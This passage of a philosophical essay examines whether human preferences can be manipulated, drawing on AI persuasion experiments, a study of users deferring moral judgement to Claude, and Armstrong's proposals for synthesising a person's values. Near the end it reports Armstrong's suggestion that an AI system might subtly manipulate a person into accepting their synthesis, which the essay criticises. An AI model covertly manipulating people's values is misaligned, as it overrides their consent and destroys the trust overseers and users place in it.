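These opinions largely went back to where they had been. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to one of the models, GPT-4o, remained after a month. For the later study, 2,782 people from the three policy experiments rated the proposals again in September 2026, a median of ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect.

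An effect that lasts ten months after a 14-minute chat is still remarkable, and participants are unlikely to have been only saying what the researchers wanted to hear. But if someone is writing instructions today for Ana's care in ten years, one conversation should hardly change the forecast of what she will want. The clinics would have to keep talking to her to change it much. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations have a larger effect than one, or whether people get used to them and stop listening.

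A short-lived change in preference can have permanent results if somebody acts on it before it fades. The fourth experiment gave people a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised donations by about 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and talking to professional canvassers raised them by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered the same people another £1 about four and a half months later, they could not detect either effect, but the charity still had the first donations. Similarly, a campaigner doesn't need to give Ana a lasting preference for comfort if she signs her instructions on the evening he visits and nobody asks her again.

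Both sets of experiments used paid volunteers who had agreed to discuss an issue. People who would never start such a conversation may respond differently, and a friend or family doctor may be more persuasive than any of the strangers in the table. The choice of issues also limits the results. The debaters in the later study picked its ten proposals because they expected to argue well for them. The earlier study began with proposals that already had moderate public support, then covered a wider range of ordinary policy questions. Neither study tested whether the same person could be persuaded first of one view and then of its opposite, or whether people could be persuaded to support something that nearly everyone finds repellent.

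### Leaving the judgement to a chatbot

In those experiments, the AI had instructions to persuade. Most chatbot users ask for help with something, and some ask the chatbot to decide what is right. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic.

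To protect users' privacy, they had one AI model discard irrelevant conversations and another rate the rest. One of the ratings was for "value judgment distortion potential", which means the risk that the assistant's values would replace the user's own. It had four levels:

- *None*: the assistant helps users clarify their own values and offers several perspectives.
- *Mild*: users occasionally ask for its opinion on values but keep the final say.
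- *Moderate*: users regularly rely on it for such judgements, for example by asking whether they are good people.
- *Severe*: users systematically hand their moral judgement over to it.

The severe level occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, the volume Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 people a day if each had one conversation. In typical cases, the assistant told users that their partner was manipulative or toxic and that they should leave, and users accepted this with little argument.

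The ratings describe a risk, and the researchers looked separately for signs that it had materialised. They found evidence of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions that went against users' own values in 0.018%. They found no cases of distorted value judgements, but they warn against reading this as good news, because they could recognise such a case only if the user expressed regret or resentment in the same conversation. Someone whose values really had changed would probably feel neither, so the method is worst at finding the cases that matter most for the argument about deference.

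A better study would measure people's values before and after months of chatbot use, and compare them with similar people who didn't use one. Without that, nobody can tell whether a woman who left her partner on Claude's advice had adopted its values or already wanted to leave. Some of these users might also have given the same authority to a priest or an older sister. The ratings are also approximate. More than 95% were within one level of a human rater's, but on a four-level scale, many moderate cases could still have been rated severe.

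In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got more approval than average. Users may have had good reason to be pleased, but if people approve most strongly of the conversations in which they gave up the most judgement, their later approval can't show that the influence was harmless.

### The same question on another day

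Every before-and-after comparison has to allow for people who would have changed their answer anyway. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured such changes for a serious moral choice. They showed participants pairs of imaginary patients and asked which patient should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as how many dependent children they had, how many years of life they stood to gain, how much they used to drink, and whether they had committed violent crimes.

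The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, six of which came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice. They did so least when nearly every feature favoured one patient, and much more often when four features favoured each.

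Nobody was pressing these people to change. Their inconsistency is similar in size to the 12% of untouched answers that crossed the midpoint in the Swedish experiment, and it gives a rough idea of how much reversal to expect without pressure. A value synthesis based on one afternoon's answers would therefore include some preferences that the person would contradict by the end of the week.

Some of the changes followed a pattern, with many participants basing their decisions on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that people could have been getting tired, which would be a reason to trust their earlier answers over their later ones, or working out what mattered to them, which would be a reason to do the opposite. One can't tell which happened from the choices alone, however many there are. The researchers would have had to ask people why they changed, and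 the choice blindness experiments suggest treating such explanations with some care.

The participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions, and transplant doctors might be more consistent. More than two-thirds of those who passed the attention checks dropped out before a third session. Two weeks is also too short to observe the kind of change Ruth expects by forty-five.

### Movable, steerable or unlimited

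People can mean three different things when they call preferences manipulable. The most modest is that the same person will give different answers at different times, and that her values may change over the years. The kidney choices show that answers change over two weeks. The end-of-history research makes it very plausible that values change over a decade, though that evidence relies on people's memories.

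A stronger claim is that a skilled persuader can move someone's preferences in a direction the persuader chooses. For opinions about policy, the AI experiments establish this firmly by the standards of social science. The researchers chose the direction beforehand, randomly assigned who talked to the persuader, and found the effect across thousands of people. The effect was modest and mostly temporary, falling from about 14 points on the day to 2 after ten months. Nobody has shown the same for values in the narrower sense of what a person cares about once she has the facts right, and the most determined attempts, in the Korean camps, mostly failed.

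The strongest claim in the argument against deference is its first premise, that pressure can move a person's preferences almost anywhere. None of this evidence shows changes nearly that large. Even the highest estimate, 26.5 points for people who started out opposed, concerns ordinary political disagreements. But the evidence doesn't refute the premise either, and it remains a conjecture about methods nobody has tested. These experiments didn't try the drugs and brain surgery that Armstrong mentions, and no ethics committee would let researchers spend years trying to make volunteers love cruelty.

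The evidence is less reassuring on the narrower claim the argument needs, which concerns the questions a synthesis has to settle. Swedish participants were most likely to correct an altered answer when their original opinion was both strong and confident. In the kidney study, participants were least consistent when the considerations were evenly balanced. Pressure seems to influence people most on questions where their own values give the least guidance, which are also the questions they are most tempted to leave to a later self.

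If Ana's preference for candour started at 100 on a scale where 50 is neutral, she would probably still clearly prefer candour after talking to the best persuader in any of these experiments. Ruth is nearly undecided about the post abroad. If she leans towards home at 55, an equally good persuader could move her to 41 by that evening, and she would want to go. Ten months later she would probably be back at about 53, but by then she might be working in a hospital on another continent with nine years left on her contract.

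## Choosing among future preferences by present values

Ruth is close to undecided, so the people she meets over the next ten years could leave her glad to be abroad, desperate to come home, or tired of surgery altogether. Anyone who wants her later preferences to guide a decision today has to choose among these possible Ruths or decide how much each counts. Doing either requires a standard, which could come from only a few sources.

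### An argument for a present standard

The case for relying on present values goes like this:

1. A person's possible later selves disagree about questions that a synthesis has to settle.
2. Preferring some of these selves to others, or weighting them, requires a standard.
3. The standard must come from the later selves, from values that somebody holds now, or from facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes.
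4. The later selves can't supply it, because each approves of its own preferences.
5. If there are independent facts about what is good, people can apply them today only by using their present judgement of what those facts are.
6. So in practice, people choose among later selves by present standards.

The "somebody" in the third premise could be someone other than Ruth, such as a designer of the synthesis. Armstrong notes that designers have their own views about how a synthesis should work. He thinks they should either let the person's views change the procedure or be aware that they are overriding those views. Present values here are the person's own unless stated otherwise.

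Someone who tries to avoid choosing by following whichever future self comes to exist still has to prefer that standard to the alternatives. The standard also gives the decision to whoever applies the most pressure.

### Leaving it to the later selves

The fourth premise isn't quite true. Many addicts disapprove of their cravings, and Cheragh will regret whatever she decides about the novel. One could therefore exclude any later self who rejects her own preferences. This would remove some candidates but keep both the contented conspiracy theorist and the man who despises conspiracy theories. It would also reward manipulators who make their victims contented.

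Another idea is to keep only what most of a person's possible futures have in common. Ruth had three. In one she has children and wants to be home, in another she thrives in her career and wants to be abroad, and in the third she leaves surgery and wants to be home. She wants to be home in two of the three. But someone could just as well divide the successful career into heart surgery, transplant surgery and children's surgery, and then she wants to be abroad in three of the five. Counting futures gives no stable answer because nothing determines how finely to divide them.

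Probabilities solve that problem, because the futures in which Ruth wants to be home have a combined probability of 70% no matter how one divides the other futures. But her employer can change the probabilities, so somebody would have to decide which influences on them to allow.

Ruth could avoid weighting her possible future selves by relying only on preferences they all share. Nearly all of them will want things such as good health, savings and a valid medical licence, so it makes sense to protect these. But these preferences don't settle whether she should take the post, and even unanimous preferences can have a bad source. If every hospital in the world teaches its surgeons to crave standing, every future Ruth who remains a surgeon may crave it.

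### Choosing from the values one has

In *Persons and the Satisfaction of Preferences*, Macintosh (1993) argues directly for choosing by present values. In his example, he wants to spend all his money on films but foresees that at fifty he will wish he had saved it and bought a house. He can't choose by both preferences, because he would have to prefer films to the house and the house to films. Macintosh concludes that rational people choose by the preferences they have now. On his account, prudent people save because they now want their later preferences satisfied, much as altruists want other people's preferences satisfied.

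Macintosh applies this to choosing what to want. Suppose you have no marbles and want as many as you can get. A man who is tired of guarding his large collection offers you five if you come to want exactly five. Your present preference ranks five marbles above none, so Macintosh says you should change it if you can. He gives the same advice if the man will hand over five marbles only if you come to hate them. You would then wish you had none, but you now want to have marbles, not to be satisfied with them.

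Present values can therefore give someone reason to become a person who doesn't share them. In Macintosh's most extreme example, a Christ-like leader who wants to minimise harm can deter an attack only by becoming a man who would want revenge. Macintosh thinks it would be rational for the leader to become that man.

These results depend on a narrow idea of rationality. Macintosh thinks rationality consists of choosing good means to one's ends. He asks anyone who wants future preferences to count to show, from means-end reasoning alone, that they should. Nagel would reject that demand, though his own principle doesn't tell Ruth which later self to follow either.

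### What a realist can say

A moral realist can object to the way the argument treats independent facts. If cruelty is bad whatever anyone thinks of it, a later self who has come to love cruelty is mistaken, and Ruth's present opinion doesn't affect that. She must use her present judgement to work out what is good, but her judgement doesn't make it good, just as a doctor's diagnosis doesn't make the patient ill.

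This reply is sound. The argument shows that people have to start from their present judgement, but not that this judgement makes later preferences good or bad. The distinction matters when Ruth disagrees with a later self who is better placed to know. If there are moral facts, Ruth has a reason to let that self correct her. If people construct their values, she has a reason only if something she values now, such as open-mindedness, gives her one.

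Armstrong builds his synthesis on the second view. He says that none of the theories on which a person's correct values already exist to be discovered gives an effective method for discovering them, and that it would be very dangerous to assume we are discovering them when we have no such method.

Wei Dai fears that Armstrong's scheme could lock in the wrong values. If total hedonic utilitarianism is true, for example, what matters is the total amount of pleasure minus pain, but the scheme might leave only a small part of the universe's resources for increasing that total. Dai would rather avoid any plan that depends on a particular view of what morality is. Dai's ideal is to understand first how to do philosophy well, and Dai sees a small hope of finding a method that most philosophically sophisticated people would recognise as clearly right, as has happened in mathematics and science.

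Armstrong replied that when someone's meta-preferences are terrible, he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences. He was also willing to add some realist assumptions, which he expected to make little difference among adequate outcomes. But that expectation depends on his own view of how those outcomes compare. If utilitarianism were true, as in Dai's example, outcomes that Armstrong considers about equally adequate could differ enormously in value.

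Another commenter answered Dai that people will at some point have to hand control to a procedure they have specified in advance. They will have to judge that procedure by what they believe at the time. Dai's own test, whether thoughtful people recognise a method as right, also depends on what people believe when they apply it. Present judgement is therefore still necessary, though Dai's worry is a reason to put off irreversible decisions.

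### Asking short questions

A person has few of their present values in mind at any moment. Someone explaining an idea isn't thinking about politics or music, though a question would bring their opinions to mind at once. *One-step hypothetical preferences* defines these accessible preferences by how the person would react to brief hypothetical interventions within a period of about a week, such as a friend's question, an email, or something on television in the background. Each intervention has to be the first in that period, so that no earlier one has influenced the reaction. The person has to think about the matter and judge one thing better than another, but doesn't have to answer.

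The questions can be strange as long as they are short. For example, Armstrong would ask whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a living tribe of them. He describes this as the smallest possible step towards Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. It concerns how a person would first react to a new problem, not what they would think if they were smarter.

Nobody could ask all these questions in practice. Armstrong thinks even one or two questions about the small violin would change how the person felt about it, which would taint any further answers. Whoever builds the synthesis has to estimate the remaining answers from patterns, such as a habit of pricing things differently in the morning and evening.

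A commenter reasonably asked why the later answers should be the tainted ones, when people's opinions usually improve the longer they think. For example, someone's first thoughts about Neanderthals may come mostly from cartoons. Armstrong can allow for longer reflection if the person's meta-preferences call for it, but he restricts meta-preferences too.

The restriction on conditional meta-preferences is aimed mainly at the wish to believe any long theory that sounds convincing. That wish would defeat the purpose of asking only short questions. Armstrong therefore accepts a conditional meta-preference only if its condition could be met by a short stream of information that is unlikely to manipulate the person. He would also give it more weight if it fits a consistent account of who the person is or wants to be. He adds that the wish to believe convincing theories might cancel itself out,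 because many theories can sound convincing. That would help someone who was equally likely to hear any of them, but it wouldn't help when a campaigner makes sure that people hear only his theory.

A conditional preference is safer when its condition is a fact rather than an effect on the person who holds it. "If pigs suffer as much as dogs, I want to stop eating them" depends on a fact that one true sentence could state, whereas "If a book about pigs convinces me, I want to stop eating them" depends only on the book's effect on the reader.

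If the period covers only one afternoon, the synthesis may fit a momentary urge, such as hunger, but over ten years other people have time to manipulate the person, and the person's values have time to drift. A week outlasts most moods and is too short for most campaigns of manipulation, although it wouldn't prevent the ten-minute conversation that Armstrong imagined.

Later preferences count only as evidence of what the person wanted during that period. Suppose a man gives up meat at fifty after watching someone kill a calf. If people who don't care about animals rarely react that way, he probably cared about them somewhat at forty. But if he gives up meat because of a drug that would put anybody off it, his later preference is no evidence of what he cared about before.

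### Four ways to stop eating meat

Martin is forty and eats meat nearly every day. He thinks that animals' pain matters a little, and he assumes that farm animals live fairly well. He likes to think of himself as someone who faces facts, and he hates it when people try to work on him. Within ten years he could become a committed vegetarian in any of these ways:

- *Reading.* Over one winter he reads several books about farming, including one by a farmer who defends it, and checks the claims that trouble him.
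- *A cult.* He joins a group that forbids meat. Within weeks it has cut him off from his friends and shamed him into believing that eating meat is wicked.
- *A drug.* Someone secretly puts a drug in his coffee that makes meat disgust him and makes him approve of his disgust.
- *A farm.* He takes a job looking after cattle because he needs the money. After six years, he finds one autumn that he can't load them onto the lorry.

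In each case, Martin at fifty doesn't want to eat meat and is glad that he doesn't. A standard that considers only what he ends up wanting can't distinguish between these later selves. The following tests consider how he changed:

| Test | Reading | Cult | Drug | Farm | Present value behind the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information: did he learn relevant truths? | Yes, if the books are accurate | Few, and it hid the other side | None | Yes, at first hand | Wanting his preferences to rest on facts |
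| Consent: did he agree to the process? | Yes | Only to the first meetings | No | To the job, but not to the change | Wanting a say in what shapes him |
| Reversibility: could he change back if he found a reason to? | Yes | Only by losing everyone he knows | Not while the drug works | Yes, though he would find it hard | Wanting to be able to correct mistakes |
| Pace: did he have time to notice and object? | Yes, months | Hardly, a few weeks | No, it happened overnight | Yes, years | Wanting to keep watch over himself |
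| Fit with his meta-preferences | Good, he faced the facts | Poor, people worked on him | Poor, for the same reason | Fairly good, though he never sought the change | Wanting to become someone he would respect |

Someone making plans for Martin at forty should give a lot of weight to what he would want after reading, and almost none to what he would want after the cult or the drug. It is less clear how much weight to give what he would want after working on the farm. Nobody warned him he would grow fond of the cattle, and he might have refused the job if they had. But he learned things he couldn't have learned from a book, and nobody arranged the lesson for their own benefit.

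The weights can determine the decision. Suppose there is a 45% chance that Martin will still eat meat at fifty, a 20% chance that he will have stopped through reading, a 10% chance that he will have stopped on the farm, and a 25% chance that he will have stopped because the cult recruited him. If every later self counts, the vegetarians lead by 55 to 45. If the cult's recruit doesn't count, the meat-eater leads by 45 to 30.

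The tests are not equally good. Pace matters mainly because people need time to notice what is happening to them, and judging by pace gives the wrong answer when a truthful film changes someone's mind in an evening or a cult takes ten years to do it. Even information is sometimes unnecessary. Suppose Martin has read the books and wants to give up meat but can't resist bacon, so he takes the drug himself. The drug teaches him nothing and works overnight, but few people would object, because he chose it and it helps him live as he already wants to.

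Someone with different values would use different tests. A man who cared most about loyalty to his family might ask whether he would still eat with his parents on Sundays after a change, and might reject the effects of reading as well as those of the cult. A mystic who valued surrender wouldn't mind losing the ability to turn back.

A realist can accept most of the table for a different reason. If there are facts about how people should treat animals, then accurate information and time to catch mistakes make Martin more likely to get those facts right. The realist would disagree with the last row, because if Martin's meta-preferences were bad, there would be no reason to want his later preferences to fit them.

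These tests are for decisions made before Martin changes. If he no longer wants steak at fifty, nobody should serve it to him on the grounds that a cult put him off it.

### Present values have a history too

Martin's taste for meat is as much a product of his past as Ana's love of candour. His parents fed him meat before he could talk, and companies have advertised it to him ever since, so perhaps pressure counts against it as well. A commenter on Ammann's work made a similar point about careers, suggesting that employers instil the part of the desire for success that money and enjoyment of the work don't explain. Ruth's wish for standing may well have such a source. Ammann agreed that there are many such examples, and thinks people can never escape the outlook of their surroundings, but can only look for processes that sometimes take them beyond it.

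One way to treat present and later preferences fairly is to put both through the same tests. Martin's taste for meat passes the tests of reversibility and pace. But he acquired it when he knew nothing about farms and was too young to consent, and he still has it partly because he hasn't looked into farms, though he would like to face the facts about them. By his own present standards, the preference he would form by reading has a better claim than his current one, so choosing by present values needn't mean keeping present preferences.

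The standards also have causes. Perhaps Martin cares about facts only because a teacher praised him for it. He can use his other values to question that one, but if all his values come from the same upbringing, they may share its faults. Any standard he adopted later would have causes too, and someone might still be able to choose them.

Manipulators are too late to change a person's present values unless they know in advance when those values will be recorded. If the cult learns that someone will record Martin's values next spring and rely on them for the rest of his life, it has a strong reason to recruit him this winter.

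### Why this moment?

It can also seem arbitrary for Martin at forty to decide for Martin at fifty. He wouldn't have wanted his thirty-year-old self to decide for him. Macintosh would answer that Martin has to choose now and has no other values to choose with. That explains why he uses his present values, but not why anyone should still follow them after he has changed. At fifty he could make the same argument for the values he has then.

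When a person can revisit a decision, it hardly matters which date's values guide it, since somebody can repeat the synthesis every few years. But frequent updates give a manipulator more chances to influence him. In Bob's case, Carroll and colleagues found that judging each new period by the preferences he had at its start could lock in his conversion. Rare updates, however, leave a person living by the values of an arbitrary date.

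### Room for moral growth

Armstrong accepts that his synthesis would keep a person's moral faults. It removes preferences that rest on false beliefs, but a bigoted or selfish person who has the facts right will get a bigoted or selfish result. Many people also consider moral growth a key part of who they are, so Armstrong has to explain how much they could still grow morally once their values were stable.

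Some of what looks like moral growth doesn't require a change in basic values. Someone who cares about human flourishing can become an anarchist after learning that anarchism promotes it. People can adopt a profession's values, or agree to become a little more anarchist in exchange for the anarchist party moving a little towards them. A society that gave everyone's preferences roughly equal weight could also make moral progress without changing those preferences.

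Making room for changes in what people ultimately care about is harder. One could arrange for someone to become slightly less selfish each year, but Armstrong thinks this feels like a cheat, because everyone already knows where the person will end up. One could instead leave some of their values open to real change. Changing values always sacrifices some efficiency, so he expects this openness to last only if something actively supports it. He compares it to caring about how one wins a game as well as whether one wins. People may accept a somewhat worse result so that they can keep learning.

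Macintosh thinks a psychologically frozen person would be broken in a way that threatened their personhood. He holds that people remain themselves through a change if their earlier preferences rationally led to it, whereas chemical brainwashing may replace them with someone else. On this view, Martin clearly remains himself after his winter of reading but may not after the drug. But the earlier preferences still determine which changes count as growth.

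### Aspiration

Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, gives the authority to the later self instead. She writes about aspiration, the work of coming to value something one doesn't yet fully appreciate. Daniel, who kept going to jazz concerts because he suspected he was missing something, is an aspirant in this sense.

Callard adapts a dilemma from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If Daniel's love of jazz follows from values he already had, he has only worked out what those values implied and hasn't become anyone new. If it doesn't, it is something that happened to him rather than something he did. Callard thinks the dilemma arises because people assume that the earlier self sets the standard for the later one, and she reverses this. An aspirant looks up to the person she is trying to become, and her present efforts succeed or fail by that person's values. This doesn't require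 the future to cause the past, because Daniel's present desires can cause everything he does even if the standard for judging them belongs to someone who doesn't exist yet.

Callard calls an aspirant's reasons proleptic, meaning that the aspirant can partly grasp them now but only the person she becomes will see them fully. In 18Forty's *How to Change Ourselves and Our Lives*, Callard applies this to people who want to become more religious. They hope to become someone who understands more than they do, so it makes little sense for them to impose rules on that person. Promises and commitments work better for what Callard calls self-cultivation, in which people already value the goal, as when someone joins a gym to get healthier.

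But Elsa could have seen herself as an aspirant when she joined the cult that venerated jazz. She might have looked up to the devoted member she hoped to become and believed that her future self would understand more. According to a condition quoted by 18Forty, something counts as aspiration only if its object is actually valuable, which could exclude many such cases. The later self then has authority because she is right about what is valuable, which is the realist's standard. But jazz may be as valuable for Elsa as for Daniel, so the condition alone can't distinguish their cases.

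Callard may also underestimate how much an aspirant's present desires contribute. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, a review of her book, argues that her aspirants respect their pursuits only intellectually and have no desire to engage in them. If Daniel was curious and enjoyed a solo here and there, then values he already had explain much of his progress. But Callard is right that he needn't treat his present taste as final. He can decide now that people who know jazz well, including the man he may become, are better judges of it than he is.

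### When nobody can change course

People who settle on the wrong values can usually change their minds. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human) could leave whole societies unable to do so. The paper uses "lock-in" to mean that some important feature of the long-term future goes from uncertain to largely settled.

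An institution run by AI systems could store its values with digital error correction, so that copying wouldn't corrupt them. Before any important decision, it could start a fresh copy of an AI system whose values had not drifted. It could also put the question to many systems with slightly different backgrounds and take a majority vote. Forethought thinks such an institution could pursue the same values for at least millions of years if it had no rivals.

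People could use these methods to preserve democracy as well as tyranny, so stability isn't bad in itself. An institution most threatens moral growth when it prevents any reasoning that might change its values, which would mean halting progress in philosophy. Forethought also considers the possibility that all institutions that continued to do philosophy would come to behave in much the same way, perhaps because some form of moral realism is true. Institutions could then keep different values only by refusing to pursue certain questions. Anyone who thinks this is possible has a strong reason to keep those questions open.

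Present values can also be too crude for the choices ahead. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who serve ants according to the ants' own concepts. In one scenario, the humans treat the ant hill as sacred. They cover Mars with laboratories to keep the ants safe but never take any ants there, because that would mean altering the hill. In another, a council must decide what ants would want if they could understand travel near the speed of light, and its members disagree about how to interpret creatures that can't grasp the question.

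Conitzer's subject is how humans could instruct an AI far more intelligent than they are, and most people can understand their own futures better than an ant can understand physics. But a seven-year-old girl has no useful opinion about whom she should marry, so it would be absurd to choose her husband using a synthesis of her current values.

### What to want and how to change

The seven-year-old may still have sensible views about how that choice should be made. She may want to make it herself when she is older, without anyone tricking her. Similarly, Martin's love of roast lamb is a present value about content, while his wish to face facts is one about how to change. If he chose among his later selves by content alone, he would reject every vegetarian, however he had become one. If he chose by how they had changed, he could accept the one who had read the books, even though he loves lamb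 now. Most of the worry about moral growth concerns values about content.

Values about how to change can still lead to a terrible result. Each of the seven Armstrongs became what the one before him wanted to be, and the last wanted to destroy all life. A few firm values about content could prevent that. Armstrong expects a strong preference against killing everyone to steer a synthesis away from that result, even if a bad extrapolation of the person's other preferences pointed towards it. But such protections should be few, because each also rules out changes that might be improvements. The eighteenth-century man who opposed rights for black people, for example, would have wanted to protect that opinion.

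People may also reject the finished synthesis. Armstrong expects that if an AI system told someone "this is what you really prefer", they would almost inevitably say no, partly because they dislike having values imposed on them. He suggests letting people help construct the synthesis, perhaps by refining a first version with them. He adds that if everyone were confident that the result was fairly safe, it might be good for the system to subtly manipulate the person into accepting it, since they might otherwise insist that their true preferences were slightly different.

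A commenter asked why the system shouldn't let the person make the change. They might learn from a capricious choice, whereas if they discovered that the system had manipulated them, they would trust it less and resist it more. Letting them choose seems better. Covert manipulation would fail the test of consent, and it is hard to excuse on Armstrong's own view that there are many adequate syntheses and no perfect one. If Ruth wants a slightly different version, hers is probably adequate too.
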